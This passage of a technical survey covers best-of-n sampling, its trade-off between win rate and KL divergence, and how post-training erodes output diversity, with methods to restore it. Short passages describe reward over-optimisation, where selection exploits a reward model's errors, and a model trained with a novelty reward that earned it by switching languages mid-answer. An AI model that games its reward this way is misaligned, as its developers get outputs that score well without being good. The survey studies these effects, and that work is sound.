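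If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 64, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula works well for long open-ended answers, but it works badly for prompts with one obvious answer. In a test with Gemma 9B, it was far off by n = 20 for prompts such as a question about the capital of France. Because the formula overestimates KL, published curves that rely on it make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

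### Close to the best possible trade

The win rate is the average of u, so the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is the reward-tilted distribution with u as the reward. Best-of-n is also a reward-tilted distribution, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), because its factor u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · log u). The two distributions are nearly the same because most chosen answers come from near the top of the ranking, where log u is almost equal to u − 1. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this relationship to place best-of-n and preference training in one family of distributions.

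The table compares best-of-n's win rate with the highest win rate any method could reach at the same KL divergence. The last two columns are for an output filter that redraws until an answer ranks in the top 1/n, which also takes n draws on average.

| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate at that KL | Win rate of the filter | KL of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% | 87.5% | 1.39 |
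| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 94.1% | 96.9% | 2.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 4.16 |

No training method can do noticeably better than best-of-n on the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better tradeoff than reinforcement learning did.

The filter gets a higher win rate than best-of-n from the same number of draws but moves further from the reference model. At the same KL divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, the filter's win rate would be 92.0 percent, two percentage points lower. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n better preserves the model's other abilities, while the filter raises the reward more for a given amount of computation. Using the filter also requires knowing which score marks the top 1/n for each prompt.

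### What the trade leaves out

Neither measure includes computation. Best-of-n makes n − 1 extra draws per answer. If training a model to the same distribution takes as much computation as three million draws, training uses less computation in total after one million answers at n = 4, 200,000 at n = 16 and about 48,000 at n = 64.

Best-of-n also can't move far from the reference model without a very large number of draws. By the KL formula, a shift of 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws per answer. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n, under strong assumptions, by a distribution tilted towards the raw reward, with a β that shrinks roughly as 1/√(2 log n). Under this approximation, halving β means raising n to its fourth power, such as from 10 to 10,000. With training, a developer can choose any β without needing more draws for each later answer.

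When preferences change, however, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

### When the reward model is wrong

A win rate of 98.5 percent means that the reward model scores the chosen answer higher in 98.5 percent of comparisons, but people may disagree with those scores. A method that searches for high scores also finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

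Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the reward model does not detect, and that these flawed answers get the highest scores. Plain sampling returns a flawed answer 0.1 percent of the time. Best-of-n returns one whenever any of its n draws is flawed. As n grows, the average reward score rises, but so does the chance of returning a flawed answer, which is 1.6 percent at n = 16, 6.2 percent at n = 64 and 63 percent at n = 1,000.

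As n grows, the estimated reward of the chosen answer keeps rising, while its actual quality can fall. Gao and colleagues described this effect in 2022, and later researchers also found it, according to *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026).

Training on the same reward has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues give it as a reason for the KL penalty, since a model that drifts too far from the reference model may exploit the reward model's errors. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. The reward-tilted distribution has no such limit, and a small β can make a rare answer thousands of times as likely if its score is high enough.

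### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Theorists have disagreed about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured success by the average true reward. They compared best-of-n with some better model π\* and asked how far short it falls. The answer depends on two quantities:

- ε is the typical error of the reward model on the reference model's answers (the square root of its mean squared error).
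- C is the average of π\*(y)/p(y) over the better model's answers, where p is the reference model. A high C means poor coverage. If π\* is the reference model with an output filter that accepts a fraction a of answers, C is 1/a, the filter's average number of draws.

They proved that no method that only draws answers and scores them can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit for best-of-n is

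C/n + ε · √n.

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because more draws give the reward model more chances to be wrong. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19, and it rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000. The theoretical optimum, √C · ε, is 0.03. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n really is worse than the optimum for every n.

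Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives each answer a weight proportional to its score above a cutoff λ, and zero below it:

p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β).

In the pessimistic method, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as in the reward-tilted distribution, so one mistaken high score does less damage. The method uses one batch of draws to estimate λ and a second for rejection sampling. It reaches the theoretical optimum, and extra draws never push its performance below the guaranteed level. In an experiment on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off.

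Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a different conclusion. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They measured success by the win rate under the true reward. They also measured the reward model's error differently, as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Developers train most reward models on pairs, and doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the answer that best-of-n picks.

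Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the pessimistic method can be far from optimal. Sriraman and Block add that in the earlier experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer draws.

The theorems are compatible because the average reward depends on how bad a bad answer is, while the win rate counts every loss equally. In the example with flawed answers, best-of-64 returns a flawed answer 6.2 percent of the time, which lowers its win rate by about six points at most. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's style. But if each flawed answer does a hundred times as much harm as a typical improvement does good, the average reward falls below that of plain sampling. Huang and colleagues' analysis is therefore more relevant to rare, serious failures, and Sriraman and Block's to everyday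 preferences. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures coincide, and both analyses find best-of-n optimal when n is chosen well.

Both papers also report that too large an n does harm. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M. With N = 64 and M = 16, the program picks at random from the best four. As N grows, this approaches the filter in the table above, and no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as in a single draw. In the example, flawed answers would stay at about 1.6 percent however many draws the program made. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n is easy to tune.

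Giving each answer a single score can also misrepresent what people want. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences. Hosseini and colleagues use a preference model to compare every pair of sampled answers, then compute a mixture of answers that no single answer would beat on average. If the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the mixture returns each answer a third of the time. On TLDR, a summarisation dataset, their sampling methods matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model without changing any weights.

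### Which method learns more from the same examples

The comparison so far has assumed that a reward model already exists. In practice developers train it, and they could instead spend that effort collecting good answers for fine-tuning. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares how much can be learned from m examples with each method.

They studied a simplified task in which each answer is a string of T bits and a fixed rule determines the correct next bit. For fine-tuning, the learner is given m prompts with correct answers and picks the rule that makes the fewest next-bit errors from a set of candidates. For best-of-n, the learner is given m answers from an unmodified base model, each marked right or wrong. The learner picks the candidate rule that best reproduces those marks and uses it as a reward model to choose among n sampled answers.

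When the true rule is among the candidates and the demonstrations follow it exactly, fine-tuning learns faster, with error that shrinks in proportion to log(T)/m. If the marks depend only on the last bit, as when a grader checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the error of best-of-n can shrink as slowly as T · log(m)/m. At T = 1,000, log T is 6.9, so the dependence on length alone can make best-of-n need about 145 times as many examples.

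The difference comes from what the reward model has to learn. If the grader marks the whole answer, the reward model can check each bit against the bits before it. If only the last bit counts, the earlier bits can be wrong without affecting the mark, so the reward model has to work through all T steps itself. With whole-answer marks, best-of-n also depends only on log T.

Somerstep and colleagues proved that the dependence on T is unavoidable for some tasks, no matter how many answers are drawn. But the minimum error they proved is small, at least 1/256 with probability at least 1/16, so the result is better evidence about how the amount of data needed grows with length than about typical accuracy.

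Best-of-n also depends on coverage, written α, which is the base model's chance of answering correctly in one draw on the prompt where that chance is lowest. The analysis uses n = log(m)/(−log(1 − α)) draws. With m = 10,000 examples, that is about 13 draws if α is 50 percent and 180 if α is 5 percent. The upper bound on the error is also about 13 times as high at 5 percent as at 50 percent.

The order reverses when the candidate rules or the demonstrations are imperfect. Somerstep and colleagues constructed a case with two candidates, neither of which reproduces the demonstrations exactly. One gets every final bit right when it continues its own text, but because of exposure bias, fine-tuning always picks the other, which gets every final bit wrong.

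Best-of-n degrades more gently in that situation. It fails only if none of its n draws is right or if the reward model misjudges at least one of them. If the best available reward model misjudges a fraction κ of the base model's answers, the chance of failure is therefore at most

(1 − α)ⁿ + n · κ.

With α at one half, κ at 1 percent and n = 6, at least 92 percent of the returned answers are right. At n = 64, the second term alone is 64 percent, so the guarantee is nearly useless. Here again, too many draws expose the reward model's errors.

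In the other reversal, the true rule is among the candidates, but the demonstrations reach the right final bit in different ways, as different people's solutions to the same problem might. Fine-tuning may then need a number of examples proportional to T, while best-of-n needs a number that doesn't depend on T. This result covers only finite sets of candidates. The table shows how the error, or the number of examples needed, depends on length in each case.

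| Candidate rules and demonstrations | Marks | Fine-tuning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule available, exact demonstrations | Whole answer | log T | log T |
| True rule available, exact demonstrations | Last bit | log T | Up to T |
| True rule unavailable, exact demonstrations | Last bit | Can fail completely | Reaches a level set by κ and α |
| True rule available, varied demonstrations | Last bit | T or worse in some cases | No dependence |

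Somerstep and colleagues use these results to interpret a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. On GSM8K, best-of-n with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew, for models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't fit the written solutions exactly. They expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-n as models become more flexible, especially on long answers.

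The comparison is based on the number of examples and leaves out the n draws that best-of-n makes for every later answer. It also assumes that a correct demonstration and a marked answer take equal effort, although marking often takes much less. If writing a solution takes ten times as long as marking one, best-of-n could have ten times as many examples for the same effort.

### Why training through a reward model can help

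Besides fine-tuning on demonstrations, developers can train a language model on preferences between pairs of answers. They can do this directly, or fit a reward model to the preferences first and then use reinforcement learning. The second method has produced the strongest results, even though the reward model can't contain more information than the preferences it learned from, and the language model's own samples add none.

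Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and found most support for one based on checking an answer being simpler than generating it. For many problems, a simple rule can recognise a good answer even though writing one is complicated, and a small amount of data is enough to learn that rule. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible models.

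Learning to judge answers could take less data than learning to generate them. To pick one option from a finite set, a learner typically needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the set's size. If there are a million possible ways of generating answers but only a thousand simple rules for judging them, choosing among the rules takes half as many examples, because log 1,000 is half of log 1,000,000.

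Best-of-n should get the same saving, because it also needs only the reward model. If so, this explanation is a reason to prefer either method to training directly on the preferences, but the choice between the two still depends on how much computation each later answer takes.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can avoid sampling n answers each time by training the model to match the best-of-n distribution with a single sample. The simplest way is to generate n answers per training prompt and fine-tune on the best one. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) compares this method with others, including BoNBoN, which adds a loss similar to that of IPO, a relative of DPO.

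*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* itself minimises the KL divergence of the trained model q from the best-of-n distribution. Substituting the factor n · u^(n−1) into that divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p) − (n − 1) · E_q[log u] − log n.

Minimising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the reward is log u, the logarithm of the answer's rank. This limits over-optimisation. For n = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile gains 8.8 nats over one at the median, but the highest-scoring answer gains only 0.15 over one at the 99th percentile. If the reward were the raw score, a mistaken score far above all others would keep pulling the model towards that answer. However, estimating u during training takes extra samples from the reference model for each prompt.

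In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a similar method. It uses a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions to balance covering all the good answers against avoiding bad ones.

A model that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would have a win rate of 94.1 percent from one draw and would make the same errors as best-of-16, including the 1.6 percent of flawed answers in the earlier example. A developer could still re-rank its output. The best of four draws from this model has the same distribution as the best of 64 from the original, so four draws would give a win rate of 98.5 percent. Real models imitate the target only approximately, so the actual reduction in draws depends on how well the training works.

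### Training a model for many draws

The opposite approach keeps the repeated draws and trains the model to make them more useful. If a program will draw 64 answers and can recognise a correct one, raising the chance that each answer is correct from 50 to 90 percent barely helps, because at least one of the 64 is already almost certain to be correct. Raising it from 1 to 2 percent increases the chance of at least one correct answer from 47 to 73 percent. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

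Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, correct for this by changing how much each example counts. Earlier work by Chow and colleagues, called inference-aware fine-tuning, had done so for best-of-n using an approximation of the selection step. For a program that succeeds if any of N draws is right, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each example's usual update by

N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N),

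where p is the model's current probability of the correct answer. With N = 64, this factor is 0.72 at p = 0.01, 0.008 at p = 0.1 and practically zero at p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. Computing the factor adds almost nothing to the computation.

The table shows results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition problems. Pass@k is how often at least one of k sampled answers was correct.

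| Training | 1 draw | 8 draws | 32 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| For N = 4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| For N = 16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| For N = 64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

The model trained for N = 16 did as well with 32 draws as the ordinary model did with 64. Since both took about the same computation to train, the new objective halved the sampling needed for that result. The standard errors are about two points, so the gains at 64 draws are probably real, while the small losses at one draw could be noise. The measure also assumes a perfect checker, and a program using an imperfect reward model might not find the correct answer among the 64.

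When reinforcement learning trains a model for best-of-n with a graded reward, it weights each answer by N · u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor. With N = 8, the top answer counts 8 times and a median one 0.06 times. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this training on a language model that writes protein sequences, where the task was to write a sequence whose tendency to repel water offsets that of a given sequence. After ordinary training, the best of 32 draws had an average reward of 8.89. After training for N = 2, the best of four draws averaged 8.84, so the model needed about an eighth as many draws for nearly the same reward. With a single draw, it did worse than the ordinary model, averaging 5.36 against 7.26.

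These objectives help only if the developer knows roughly how many draws the program will make. On MATH, the model trained for N = 64 was the best of the four models at 64 draws. But at four draws it solved 28.5 percent of the problems, while the model with ordinary training solved 29.6 percent and the model trained for N = 4 solved 30.5 percent.

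## Restoring variety after post-training

Drawing many answers helps only if the answers differ, and after post-training they often don't. Researchers call this loss of variety *diversity collapse*. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10 percent of them Astrid.

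Base models, which have had no post-training, give far more varied answers than post-trained models, but worse ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts and grouped the answers by meaning. Answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into 8.1 groups per prompt on average, and those from the post-trained version fell into 2.6. A reward model scored the base answers 1.3 on average and the post-trained answers 7.6.

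### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between outputs.

The versions belong to three lines of training, all from the same base model:

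- *Think* models learned from 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed this fine-tuning.
- *Instruct* models started from the fine-tuned Think model. They went through the same three stages, but with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples from a wider range of sources and without the reasoning.
- *RL-Zero* models had only reinforcement learning.

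The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The Instruct figure for fine-tuning covers both rounds.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | | 93% |

The second round of fine-tuning restored about 40 percent of the variety the Instruct line had lost in the first, and then DPO removed most of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in the Think line to its two similar teachers. This explanation is plausible, but the two lines differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

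A controlled experiment supports their explanation. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on equally large sets of short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics produced output with a narrower range of topics.

The stage at which variety falls differs between model families. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that it fell at every stage in OLMo 2 7B, including reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger ones mostly wrote less varied stories.

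Measures of wording can miss the collapse. On creative writing, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning between its outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model wrote much the same story in different words.

### How much of the loss is worth having back

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained. On mathematics problems, 57 to 64 percent remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38 percent and less than 10 percent remained, so most of the variety lost there was in programs that didn't work.

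The RL-Zero models' outputs remained varied partly because the models were still unreliable. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

The trade-off between quality and variety is harder to judge for stories, which have no correct answer. A language model judge preferred stories by the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. But 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with only about 2.6 for 16 from either post-trained model. Post-training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but may not help if they want 16 different ones.

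Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the training. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested only one such remedy. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which restored almost no variety and made the models less accurate. This rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the collapse, but provides little evidence about other ways of controlling output after training.

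### Good tokens far down the list

Banayeeanzade and colleagues make a more detailed case against one kind of post-hoc control, the truncation rules such as top-k, top-p and min-p. They define *validity* as the total probability of all valid outputs, and *diversity* as

e^H / (number of valid outputs),

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the valid outputs alone. In the earlier example of a prompt with ten answers, the filtered model had an entropy of 0.50 nats, which gives a diversity of about 17 percent.

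Truncation keeps the most probable tokens, so it works well only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this property *order calibration*. To test it, they forced a model to use a particular token, let it finish the text by greedy decoding, and had another model judge the result.

In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to continue a story that began with "In". The 201st most probable next token led to a story about Obsidian City that scored 10 out of 10, while the 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. The 507th made the first word "Inebriated" and scored 10, but the 508th led to a story that switched to Chinese mid-sentence and scored 5. Even the 35,007th token, "Darth", began a story that scored 10. Any probability cutoff that keeps "Inebriated" also keeps "Ineeded", because the token that produced "Ineeded" is more probable.

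Small losses at each step compound over a whole text. If a cutoff removes 10 percent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, about 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of the valid outputs remain reachable. After 50 steps, only 0.5 percent remain.

Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose there are m steps at which every cutoff faces a trade-off: if the share of kept tokens that are valid is at least e^(−η), then the share of valid continuations that survive is at most e^(−ρ). Any cutoff that produces valid texts with probability at least 1 − δ can then reach at most

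exp(−ρ · (m − log(1/(1 − δ))/η))

of the valid outputs, whenever the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The proof treats validity as a budget. The shares of valid tokens multiply along the text, so only log(1/(1 − δ))/η steps can be looser than η allows, and every other difficult step loses valid continuations.

With 20 difficult steps, a loss of 10 percent at each (ρ = 0.105), η = 0.05 and a required validity of 90 percent, about two steps can be loose, so at most 15 percent of the valid outputs stay reachable. This limit falls exponentially as the number of difficult steps, m, grows.

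A less obvious assumption of the theorem is that the program picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps. A real sampler rarely picks an improbable token, so keeping a few bad ones does much less harm than the theorem implies. Plain sampling at T = 1 has no cutoff, so it can produce every valid text, but it produces most of them too rarely.

### Too much probability on a few good tokens

A model that ranked tokens perfectly would still produce too little variety if it gave nearly all its probability to the top few valid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say a model has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that continue from it.

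Suppose ten digits are valid at some step and rank above all other tokens, and each token is 63 percent as likely as the one ranked just above it. Invalid tokens then have a combined probability of 1 percent. The ten digits have the same entropy as 5.6 equally likely digits, so diversity is 56 percent. For a sequence of three digits, validity is 97 percent but diversity falls to 18 percent. A second theorem covers distributions of this shape. As the required validity approaches 100 percent, diversity at least halves at every step that has more than one valid token.

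Raising the temperature also makes invalid text more likely, as in the ten-answer example. Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for two tasks in which they knew every valid answer: naming a US state and writing random digits. The trade-off between validity and diversity became steeper as the number of digits rose from two to four.

They also tried a cutoff based on the number of valid tokens at each step, without using which tokens were valid. On the US states, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached perfect validity and diversity with this cutoff and a suitable temperature. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and post-hoc control could have repaired the collapse completely with the right cutoff at each step. The same cutoff fell short when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, so the model's ranking was wrong in that case.

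Across 14 models from several families, larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones. In another test, on open-ended writing, a program chose the first two tokens of each text only from tokens the judge had found valid. This gave an average distance in meaning of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cutoff. Each rule used its most varied setting with at least 80 percent validity. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.15, so the lead over top-k is uncertain.

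The open-ended results also depend on the judge, which agreed with human labels on 81 percent of 100 texts. Errors at that rate would make valid and invalid tokens look interleaved even if a model had ranked them perfectly. The judge was also strict. In the comparison with human labels, a text needed a score of about 9 to count as valid, and a story that opened "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" got 8. The results for digits and states are stronger evidence because they don't need a judge.

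Neither theorem applies to a filter that can recognise valid text. Such a filter could keep "Inebriated" and reject "Ineeded".

### A preference for the typical

Part of the collapse may come from the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters prefer familiar text, so that the reward a model learns from is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p(y),

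where p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives an optimum proportional to

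p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good answers, the bias therefore works like a low temperature. If α equals β, the bias squares the base model's probabilities. In the ten-answer example, the common answer goes from 90 to 8,100 times as likely as each rare one, and its share of the valid answers rises from 91 to 99.9 percent.

In theory, sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1 + α/β would cancel the bias. But samplers apply temperature to one token at a time, and no real model reaches the theoretical optimum exactly. A developer can instead change what training rewards.

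### Training on rare but good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the training pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Standard DPO would use the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one, while DivPO uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and the most typical of the low-scoring ones. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual an answer was using its probability under the model, how often its words appeared in the pool, or a language model's judgment.

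When all valid answers are equally good, as when a model is asked to invent people, DivPO trains the model to prefer rare answers to common ones. On that task, it produced up to 45.6 percent more variety in names, cities and occupations than DPO, and up to 30 percent more than the original model, without a loss of quality. Raising the original model's temperature instead sharply reduced quality. In a second test, DivPO increased "story diversity" by 74.6 percent, but the model wrote only five keywords for each story, so the result is weak evidence about complete stories.

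Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, draws eight answers to each prompt and has a classifier decide which of them are equivalent in meaning. Each answer's reward is

quality × (share of the other answers that differ from it).

Suppose two kinds of answer have qualities of 1 and 0.8. Reinforcement learning on quality alone, without a KL penalty, would end up producing only the better kind. DARLING reduces the reward for a kind of answer as it becomes more common, because more of the other answers match it. If the better kind has a share s, the two expected rewards are 1 − s and 0.8s. These are equal at s = 0.56, so training settles on a mix of both kinds.

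The baseline is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. DARLING skips this step, as does one version of GRPO in the table. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests. Variety is the number of answers out of ten with different meanings on the NoveltyBench benchmark.

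| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | GRPO without division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING scores best in both columns for both models. On the smaller model, though, more than half of its win-rate lead over GRPO comes from dropping the division. Its lead in variety comes from the new reward. DivPO had a lower win rate than GRPO but kept much more variety, though less than the original model.

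The variety scores probably overstate DARLING's gains somewhat, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. The quality scores can also fail to reflect problems. One prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said the reasoning wasn't needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers, but justified each at length. On a set of hard prompts, the smaller model's win rate was 31.1 percent with DARLING and 33.9 percent with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

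How a variety reward defines "different" matters as much as the reward itself. When Li and colleagues rewarded new four-token sequences instead of new meanings, the number of different answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

DivPO and DARLING try to restore variety by rewarding it. Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss. They treat writing as two decisions, what to write about (z) and how to write it (y), and aim for the distribution

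Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

summed over the possible subjects z, where x is the prompt. R is the base model's distribution over subjects and Q is the post-trained model's way of writing about a given one. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces both.

One method puts short tags, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "LOCATION: Baghdad", before each passage of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning examples also have tags before the answer, but the loss almost always excludes them, so the model learns how to answer without learning which subjects are most common in the fine-tuning data. At inference, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

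The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name across many stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With tags | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

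On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest models averaged 62.3 percent accuracy with tags and 62.4 percent without. Across sampling temperatures, the model with tags wrote more varied stories at the same judged quality.

The method needs tags both in pretraining and at generation time. The one-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 7.06 when pretrained without tags, much closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The fully trained 2.5-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 7.01 when it generated text without them. The pretraining requirement makes the method hard to apply to an existing model, because a developer would have to pretrain it again. The models were also small and were not trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the tags would preserve variety through those stages.

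A program can imitate the tags without training by having the model plan first. One baseline in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) samples a plan at temperature 1.2, then writes the answer at the default temperature. Springer and colleagues tried a similar method on existing Qwen and Llama models, and also asked the models for several different stories at once. Variety remained well below that of the base models.

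### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about prompting. Their method, *verbalized sampling*, asks the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. They argue that a collapsed model returns the most typical response to a prompt. A request for one coffee joke therefore gets the same joke each time, while a request for five with probabilities gets a list of different jokes, because that is what such a list typically contains. Ideally, the list approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

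In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities had a KL divergence of no more than 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. But when asked for one state at a time, models kept returning California and Texas.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems with Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 percent after fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent, roughly two thirds of the base model's level.

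Human raters also found the outputs more varied, though much of the effect may come from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The ratings for poems were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities may matter more for poems than for jokes.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. Llama 8B's first 100 answers included 92.4 percent of the correct ones with a plain request for all answers and 93.8 percent with a version that included probabilities. For GPT-4o, the plain request did better, at 92.8 percent compared with 87.2 percent.

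Asking for several answers at once lowered quality more in smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, than in larger ones. Having larger models reason before writing the answers avoided the loss and sometimes improved quality.

### Switching between two models

Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo) gets variety from the base model by having it write a text together with the post-trained model. A rule decides which model supplies each token. In the best version, the post-trained model writes punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model writes when its top token has a probability below a threshold, a sign that many continuations are plausible. Raising the threshold gives more of the text to the base model, which contributes most near the beginning, where a story's characters or a holiday destination are still undecided.

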